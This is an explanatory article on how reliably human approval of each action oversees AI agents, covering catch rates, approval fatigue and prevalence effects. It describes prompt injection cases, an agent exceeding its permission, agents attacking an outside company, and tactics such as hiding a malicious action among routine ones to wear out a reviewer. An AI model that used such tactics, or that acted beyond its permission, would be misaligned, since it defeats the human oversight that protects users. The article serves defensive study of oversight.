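# Can a human who approves every message reliably stop a capable AI agent from doing harm?

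## What a human message relay is and what it has to stop

A human message relay is an arrangement in which an AI agent can affect the outside world only through messages that a person has read and approved. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to search files, run commands, send email or make payments. A "message" is anything the agent submits for approval, including a payment or the deletion of a folder. The person who approves or refuses messages is the reviewer, called the "gatekeeper" in older writing. The arrangement is appealing because, if a person must approve every message, the agent should do nothing worse than a sensible person would agree to. This depends on the reviewer repeatedly seeing what matters in each message and judging it correctly.

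### One message through the relay

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and then send an external auditor only the summary totals. The agent works through the invoices, writes a file called report.csv, and proposes an email to the auditor with that file attached. It cannot send the email itself. The system holds the email and shows a reviewer an approval prompt, a screen with some description of the action and a way to accept or refuse it. If the reviewer accepts, the system sends the email. Otherwise, the agent learns of the refusal and usually tries something else.

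Two of these steps matter more than they seem to. The first is writing the description. If the agent writes it, the reviewer is judging the agent's account of the email and may never look at the email itself. Hossain and colleagues therefore want a separate monitor to record the actual tool, file and recipient. The second is execution. The system must run exactly what the reviewer approved, so Hossain and colleagues want it to check again if any detail changes after the review.

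A strict relay also gives the agent no other channel to the outside world, and few real products go that far. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default edits files and runs commands there freely, and asks the user only before going further, for instance onto the network. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had an even looser arrangement, since the model itself judged when to ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in tests on 607 tasks, the model asked on 92% of the occasions that called for a confirmation. On the other 8%, even a careful user would have had no request to review.

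Checking the finished work does not fill such gaps. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a coding agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code it hands over.

### From the confinement problem to the approval prompt

The worry is older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and described ways a program might leak. It could write to a file that its owner can open later. It could vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program can read a signal from the changes in the machine's speed. It could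 even encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner is entitled to receive. Lampson thought that a strict format could reduce the leak through the bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take far more drastic measures.

Cutting the program off from every other program would confine it, but Lampson dismissed that as impractical. Some messages, such as the bill and the email to the auditor, have to go out. A relay is an attempt to control these legitimate channels by having a person review what goes through them.

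Lampson also noticed that a program doing its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, while a program that leaks generally leaves no sign. Anyone who judges a relay by complaints will therefore learn of its errors but may miss its leaks.

The idea of a human gatekeeper comes from a proposal to keep advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenged the proposal by playing the AI in role-playing games against volunteer gatekeepers, who had only to decide whether to let the AI out. Under the suggested rules, a gatekeeper did not lose by accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The rules thus excluded the normal case for a message relay, where the reviewer's whole job is to accept useful-looking outputs one after another. A forum commentary,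 *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, suggests that the games helped convince the early AI safety community that containment was a dead end, and describes a recent report by the think tank RAND as an attempt to revive the idea.

Commercial developers also adopted the relay, because they had built agents that could buy things and send email, and asking the user first was the simplest safeguard available. Operator asked before it completed a purchase. ChatGPT agent, which could do a piece of office work from start to finish, followed in July 2025 and asked permission before "actions of consequence" (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*). Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent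 mode, where they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

The use of human message relays may already be declining. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, would by default send proposed actions to an automated check instead of to the user. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

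### Four sources of harm

Developers classify the dangers differently. OpenAI's card for Operator sorts them by who is misaligned, meaning at odds with what the agent ought to be doing: the user, the model or the website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* leaves out the user and splits the model's failings into finer categories. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and adds structural risks, which arise among many actors and which nobody reviewing one agent's email can see. Together, these lists give a reviewer four things to worry about: an honest mistake, an agent that an outsider has hijacked, a user with bad intentions, and an agent pursuing its own aims.

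As Anthropic remarks, the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. But someone has to recognise the action first, and that task differs among the four causes.

An agent may make an accidental error, such as attaching last quarter's totals or picking the wrong auditor from the address book. Nobody designed the error to look right, so a reviewer who compares the message with the task has a fair chance of spotting it. Such mistakes used to be common. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. A user could undo eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. Because that figure is so close to the 92% of occasions on which the model asked for confirmation,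 OpenAI may have counted a mistake as averted whenever the user had a chance to stop it.

A harder kind of mistake is what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but exceeds its permission to reach it. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In the invoice case, the agent might add the raw invoice rows because an auditor would probably find them useful. The addition looks like good work, so to refuse it, the reviewer has to remember what the agent had permission to do.

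In Hossain and colleagues' version of the case, the raw rows get into the file through prompt injection, which is planted text that makes an agent act against its user's wishes. One of the vendors has sent a note with hidden instructions, and the agent reads it and copies the rows into report.csv. Comparing the message with the task helps much less here, because the user allowed email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The message is forbidden because of what happened several steps earlier, so catching it depends on whether the reviewer knows that history. The attacker has also had time to think about what would pass, but usually cannot see the reviewer's answers.

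A relay may be worth nothing against a malicious user, because in most of these products the user is also the reviewer. Someone who tells the agent to send the supplier list to a competitor will approve the email that does it. OpenAI used other safeguards against this danger in Operator, mainly training the model to refuse, which it did on 97% of a set of harmful tasks. A relay can help only if the reviewer is somebody else, such as a colleague in the finance department. That colleague has to judge the user's instructions themselves, because the message carries them out faithfully.

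The last kind of agent pursues a goal its user does not share. It writes the message, chooses when to submit it, and may write the description too. It also learns from each refusal what this reviewer objects to, and it can send harmless messages indefinitely. A record of good behaviour is decent evidence about an agent that makes honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about this kind. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see such behaviour in practice, though it tested every model for it. Some months later, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and attacked an outside company, which makes the case harder to treat as hypothetical.

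A result for one of these sources does not carry over to the others. If reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong attachments, we would still know very little about how well they would do against an agent that has studied them.

### Catch rate, false alarms and prevalence

The catch rate is the share of harmful messages that the reviewer stops. The miss rate, which engineers often call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful messages that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate, often called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless messages that the reviewer refuses. Judging a reviewer requires both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses every message has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless. Prevalence is the share of all submitted messages that are harmful, and it doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill.

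Hossain and colleagues measured both rates for people using an ordinary prompt, one with a short description of the action. Twenty volunteers made 240 decisions, half of them on harmful proposals. They approved 66 of the 120 harmful ones and 110 of the 120 harmless ones, which gives a catch rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of about 8%. Suppose the same people reviewed 1,000 messages of which 20 were harmful, a prevalence of 2% picked purely for illustration:

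| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 11 (missed) | 9 (caught) | 20 |
| Harmless | 898 | 82 (false alarms) | 980 |
| Total | 909 | 91 | 1,000 |

Nine out of ten refused messages are harmless. That alone could teach a reviewer that refusing is mostly a waste of time. Reviewers would probably also do worse than the table shows, because half the messages the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them more reason to stay alert than people who see one harmful message in fifty.

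The overall approval rate is 73% in the study and 91% in the table, although the reviewers are equally careful in both. The rates differ only because the mix of messages does, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Two reviewers could each approve 970 of the 1,000 messages above and still differ greatly in how many harmful ones they stop. One might refuse all 20 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 at random and on average stops fewer than one of the 20.

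An approval rate limits the share of harmful messages that reviewers can be catching. If 10% of messages are harmful and reviewers refuse 3% of all messages, they catch at most three in ten of the harmful ones. But this requires knowing what share of messages are harmful, and in real use hardly anyone does, because a harmful message that got through looks the same in the log as any other approved message. Measuring the actual catch rate requires planting messages already known to be harmful, or rechecking old decisions with better information than the reviewer had.

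### How many messages, and how bad a miss

Whether a reviewer who catches 99% of harmful messages is reliable depends on how many messages they review. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful. The chance that at least one harmful message gets through is about 1% over 1,000 messages and about 63% over 100,000. (With prevalence p, miss rate m and N messages, the chance is 1 − (1 − pm)^N.) Anthropic describes developers as answering dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so a company with 500 developers answering 200 prompts each could reach 100,000 in a single day.

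The formula assumes that misses are independent. This may be roughly right for honest mistakes, but an adversary would try to break the assumption by finding one kind of message that the reviewer does not understand and sending more of the same. If the agent can retry without penalty and the reviewer catches each attempt with 90% probability, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

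The size of the harm also matters. For its analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Eleven misses at the bottom of that scale are a minor annoyance. For reversible harms, it makes sense to track the average loss, which is the number of misses times the cost of repairing each one. At the top of the scale, the chance of even one miss matters more than the average, because the company may not survive it.

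So a claim of reliability can be checked only if it includes the number of messages, the size of the harm and the acceptable probability of that harm. Suppose reviewers see 100,000 messages, 100 of them disastrous, and their company wants less than a 1% chance that even one disastrous message gets through. The reviewers then need a catch rate of about 99.99%. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a catch rate of 45% with the ordinary prompt.

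## How attention falls as approvals accumulate

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as they answer more approval prompts. A reviewer who reads carefully in the morning may no longer do so by the afternoon. The largest direct test comes from Anthropic, which published the results in August 2026 to support its change to Claude Code's default.

### One dangerous command per session

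Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

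The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, which is a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only 6 cases did the tester refuse a command that it had allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

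| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both human and automated review, and stopped a command whenever either objected, would have caught 943 commands, six more than with the automated reviewer alone. People refused about 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, which is worse than their average.

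Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer did equally well at any point. Even the testers' early rate was very low, though. If every tester had matched it, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so fatigue within the session doesn't explain most of the misses in this experiment.

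The fall is also a little uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people, and Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. Part of the decline could arise because people who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read each one.

Sampling error is small, at about two percentage points either way with 1,053 testers. Anthropic's stake in the result is a bigger concern, because it commissioned the study, built the automated reviewer and was about to make that reviewer the default. It also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the automated reviewer in this experiment, so we can't tell how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes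 about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmations do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automated reviewer. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, particularly its claims about prompt injection.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Someone who believes a machine is disposable may approve a destructive command even while paying attention. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The catch rate among developers guarding their own work is probably higher than 13.6%, but the experiment gives no way to estimate how much higher.

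### What users do with prompts at work

Anthropic's usage data come from real projects but don't include a catch rate. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%), but that rate isn't enough by itself to tell whether they are careless. It is more telling to compare it with how they treat plans, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to accept before it starts.

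So the people who approve almost every command can still say no. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a user may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach, and few people have preferences about a command that lists files. But it does suggest that users read plans. Late in their sessions, the testers in the experiment refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more than the 3% rate at which Claude Code users refuse ordinary prompts.

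Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

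*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that these rules reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. A user who allowed Python for one harmless script has also allowed every later script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage to users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts. According to the paper, such users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session.

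Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

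Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review: 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also reported more approval without close review, so prompts may get the least attention where an agent has the most freedom. These findings are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit the habit.

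*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading long runs of approvals as growing trust, because habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver can also produce them. A tool that learned its user's preferences from past approvals could grant permissions that the user had never thought about.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People can do far better than Anthropic's testers did. In a developer's browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about 66% of them.

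The gap is even wider for crude threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the commands that the developer classed as obviously destructive, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. The testers missed 86.4% of Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands, which are perhaps the closest equivalent.

Some of the players' success came from being suspicious of everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. A paid reviewer who did that would soon hear complaints. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every command.

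Players in the game also got better over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, whether they completed many commands or few. This is only a hint that attention declines, because the games were short and the developer suggests that the stress of the clock running out could have caused the late mistakes.

The players had chosen a game about catching threats, lost points for missing one, and met another every few commands. The testers did not know there was anything to catch, and each met only one dangerous command in a whole session. Being forewarned and seeing threats more often both gave the players an advantage, and the two sets of results cannot separate these effects.

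Prevalence can't fully explain how many threats people miss, however. Half the proposals in the study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, a larger share than in the game, yet volunteers caught only 45% of the harmful ones with the ordinary prompt. Those proposals resembled normal office work, whereas many of the game's threats were visible in the command itself.

### Why people miss what is rare

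The closest parallel to the gap between testers and players comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. They added them slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of all images. The radiologists did not recognise which cases had been added, and they missed 30% of the added cancers.

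Nine months after that phase ended, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half the images showed cancer. This time they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so those seven were visible in the images.

As with the testers and the players, whether the radiologists knew they were in a study changed along with prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed real patients depended on them. This suggests that high stakes alone do not protect people from missing rare things, which also bears on Anthropic's experiment.

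An effect of this size would explain about half of the gap between the players' 66% and the testers' 14%, if it applied equally to approving commands. The odds of catching a cancer were about three times as high in the laboratory as in the clinic. The players' 66% catch rate amounts to odds of about two to one, and dividing those odds by three gives a catch rate of about 40%. This isn't a reliable estimate, since reading mammograms and approving commands are very different tasks. But it suggests that rarity and surprise may matter a good deal and still leave much of the gap to other causes, such as the artificial environment or a failure to understand the command.

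A reviewer can miss a target by failing to tell it from everything else or by wanting more evidence before objecting. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's ability to tell them from harmless items barely changed, but people needed stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more of them. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller than the published average. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

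The shift was larger when people were told after each trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, they almost always learn from that feedback that there was no target. Users probably learn the same thing from approval prompts, because they approve hundreds in a row, the work continues and nothing bad happens. Refusing a harmless command is an immediate nuisance, while a missed leak may never be discovered.

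In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage, has provided data on about 200 million searches. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

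Airport Scanner players found plenty of contraband but missed the particular items that almost never came up. A person reviewing an agent's messages might likewise see enough risky deletions to stay alert to them and still overlook a leak through a service that no earlier message had used. An estimate based on the overall prevalence of harmful messages would then overstate how reliably the reviewer catches the rarest kind.

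This problem seems hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried in earlier work, only one of which succeeded. Forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together, probably the first things a manager would try, didn't help. Adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback did help, but it also increased false alarms.

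### Watching, repetition and trust in the machine

Rarity would be a problem even for a fresh reviewer, but attention also declines over time. The classic work on this decline began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators hunting submarines missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half-hour and then more gradually, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss typically came in the first 15 minutes.

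The same chapter reports that people detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If that carries over to approval prompts, a reviewer would scrutinize each message less effectively when an agent submits 100 an hour than when it submits ten, whatever the share of harmful ones.

Mackworth's finding may not fully apply to approvals, because his pointer moved on whether or not anyone was looking, while an approval prompt waits for an answer. Researchers still disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of argument over whether tired observers become worse at telling signals from noise or just more reluctant to report them. A third possibility is that they stop looking for a while. Any of these would make a reviewer catch fewer harmful actions, but the remedies could differ.

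Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The benefit of feedback seems to conflict with the finding that feedback makes rare targets easier to miss, and a company designing a relay could not assume that either result would hold for its reviewers. Breaks seem safer to rely on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that scheduled breaks and rotations still work after a reviewer's own judgement has begun to slip.

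Habituation is a separate process in which a person's response to something weakens as they see it repeatedly. It can happen without a long watch or tiredness. Security researchers have studied it because computers show people so many warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds with just three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, a brain imaging study, connects "warning fatigue" with repetition suppression, a reduced response of nerve cells to a repeated stimulus.

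If approval prompts work like other warnings, most of the loss of attention would come in the first few minutes of using a product, well before the fiftieth prompt. This might help explain why Anthropic's testers did so poorly even early in a session. They may have arrived with a habit formed by years of clicking through dialogue boxes, though Anthropic did not test this. Reading faster does not necessarily mean missing more, because people need less time for a message they recognize. But faster reading becomes dangerous when the one prompt that matters has the same layout and button as all the others.

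A reviewer may also show automation bias toward the agent, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them as closely as the situation requires. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely while busy with other tasks. Developers are normally busy in this way when an agent keeps interrupting them.

The best figures on agents come from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents had submitted during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Greater leniency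 towards all code alone doesn't explain the rise, because approval of agents' code also rose relative to approval of human code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human code and 30.7% of agents' code, but by June they approved agents' code about ten percentage points more often than human code.

Approval rates may instead have risen because the agents got better. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This evidence is limited, though, because approving a change naturally takes fewer comments than asking for corrections. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that more likely reflects a backlog than slower reading, so it is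 inconclusive.

These reviewers were also judging finished code, which they could study at leisure, and they still approved well under half of what they saw. Claude Code users already approve nearly every command, so their approval rate has much less room to rise.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each approval uses up some of the reviewer's attention, even a harmless message leaves the reviewer less able to judge the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a formula and simulated it. No human reviewers took part, and Turan chose the numbers in the formula instead of fitting them to data.

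In the model, a reviewer's reliability r is the probability of catching a dangerous action. The load is the number of actions the reviewer has had to judge so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the load that they can bear before they begin to tire:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to a load of 25. At a load of 45, they are 20 actions over capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. At 65, they are 40 over, and reliability is 0.2. It stays at 0.2 at higher loads, which represents a reviewer who approves nearly everything but still notices one danger in five.

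Turan applied the formula to a list of 125 coding actions, 83 of which he had labelled as either needing approval or deserving to be blocked. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, let the low scorers through and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. Danger could therefore get through because the guard had underrated it or because the reviewer was tired. Turan varied how much the guard sent on:

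| Capacity C | Share sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Danger let through at the best setting | Danger let through when the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Extra review can let more dangerous actions through, because the reviewer becomes less reliable as they review more actions. With a capacity of 25 and all 125 actions in the queue, the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 0.2 by the last 60 or so. If the guard sends on only 64%, the queue has 80 actions, and only about 15 are reviewed at that reliability. The guard lets through some dangerous actions that the reviewer never sees, but that loss is smaller than the gain from having a fresher reviewer for the rest.

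The formula also shows when an action should skip review. Suppose a queue runs well past a load of 65 and its first action is removed. The reviewer would certainly have caught that action if it was dangerous, so removing it loses one perfect check. But every action behind it moves up one place, and the small improvements in reliability add up to 0.8 of a perfect check. Removing the action therefore reduces the expected number of misses if it is less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average action behind it. Most routine commands would easily meet that condition.

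An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by surrounding one malicious action with routine ones, because the reviewer may be worn out when the malicious one arrives. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack surrounded by 50 routine actions had a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack had no chance until there were about 100 routine actions, after which it began to work.

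It is unclear how well these results apply to real people. Turan's list was far more dangerous than ordinary work, and he points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers began at about 17%, compared with 100% in the model. The argument for sending less still holds, because the rule depends on how far reliability falls relative to where it started. If reliability fell from 17% to 5% instead of from 100% to 20%, the threshold would drop only from 80% to about 70%. But the benefit would be much smaller, since such reviewers would catch at most about one danger in six even if they were spared every routine command.

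The model may also understate the benefit. It leaves out the effect of prevalence. A guard that removes routine commands makes dangerous ones a larger share of what remains, which should make the reviewer more willing to object. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's observers did after a break. Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to real reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends limiting how much each person reviews in a given period and planting test messages. An organisation that placed those tests at different points in a shift could estimate its own reviewers' capacity instead of relying on Turan's figure of 25.

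## Whether reviewers understand what they approve

A well-rested reviewer who reads every prompt can still approve something harmful. The prompt may show a command but not what it will do. The reviewer may not know enough about the subject to judge the action. Or a proper check may take as long as doing the work, which removes the reason for having an agent.

### Approving a script without seeing it

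Suppose a coding agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script called setup.py, a common name for a file that installs software. The approval prompt shows the script's name but not its contents, so anyone who approves the command approves whatever the script contains. It might only install the software, or it might also send the user's passwords to a stranger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* takes this example from one of its 290 public reports of file damage and leaks, which date from February 2024 to March 2026.

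A reviewer may read an accurate description of a command and still not know what it will do. The independent monitor that Hossain and colleagues wanted would record `python3 setup.py`, which is accurate but gives the reviewer no new information. Even reading the script may not be enough, because a script can call other code. The same paper describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a project. If an attacker has tampered with a package that the project uses, the build can also read the user's login key for other machines. The agent may know no more about this than the reviewer does, so it could honestly request approval for a command that steals a key.

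User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. These include the 80 in which the user had turned prompts off and 31 in which the prompt told the user too little for an informed decision, with some reports in both groups. The 31 matter more for a relay because those users had a prompt in front of them. They make up about a tenth of the reports, but the share might have been larger if fewer users had turned prompts off. This share can't be turned into a miss rate, because nobody published a report each time a user correctly refused a bad command.

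Some of the damage also came to light too late for the user to learn from it. In cases where the researchers could tell when the user noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which were typically silent thefts of credentials. The real share is probably higher, because victims can't report a leak they never notice. Among cases where the researchers knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

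The paper's remedy is a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. The user then judges the effects instead of guessing them from a command. This works for edits and deletions, but it can't undo the leak of a password, so the filesystem has to get the user's approval before the agent reads anything secret.

### How practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Almost half of the interviewees said they only partly understood what agents did, or did not understand it at all. Survey respondents were more confident, with 73% saying they fully understood, but 63% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

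When asked how they handle permission requests, 48% of respondents said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter look at the command or title. None of these habits would show them what setup.py contains.

Practitioners fill the gap with rules of thumb. Nearly all (98%) are more willing to grant read permission than other kinds, and 67% are less willing to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. Neither rule protects much against a hijacked agent, because a leak begins with reading and the harmful step may fit the task, as the email to the auditor did.

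The study recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and how. Practitioners already care about this, and it would help them focus on actions where a mistake would be permanent. But a tool can label a command as reversible only if it can determine what the command will do, so the label on a script that nobody has examined would be a guess.

### Working with a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Every task contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a CV made the agent recommend that candidate. In another, the agent arranged a medical appointment, then booked a flight and mentioned the user's recent heart surgery in the booking. In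 a third, the agent added $10 to one taxi company's fare to make a rival look cheaper.

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. When the only protection was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", which Li and colleagues count as perceiving the attack, and 2.7% also described correctly how it worked. A reviewer can refuse a message without knowing how the attack works, so the 8.6% is closer to a catch rate.

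Even so, this figure isn't quite a catch rate. The rate across all participants was 14.1%, yet the paper also counts 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having perceived an attack. Each person faced three attacks, so the lower figures are probably averages per task. The paper has no false alarm rate because every task included an attack.

The participants were also using an agent's work without approving each message, which made some attacks harder to notice than they would be in a relay. One email agent sent private information to the attacker and then deleted the evidence. A reviewer who had to approve each email would at least have seen that one. A relay would not have helped with the taxi fares, because the false price would have looked just as plausible in an approval prompt.

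Li and colleagues compared the disclaimer with two stronger warnings. A reminder beside every answer raised the share of users who noticed something to 20%. An alert that interrupted users when the agent produced suspicious output, and that they had to acknowledge, raised the share to 25%. With that alert, 17.2% could describe the attack. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between the warnings are less certain than the general pattern.

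The alert helped most where people could check its suspicion quickly:

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can look over a cover letter in a minute, but checking a fare means looking it up elsewhere. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the check easy.

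But three quarters of the answers still reported nothing unusual after a well-timed alert. A real product would also have to recognise suspicious output before it could raise an alert, and false alerts would soon get people used to clicking through. People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often trusted agents more afterwards, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was well protected.

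### When expertise helps

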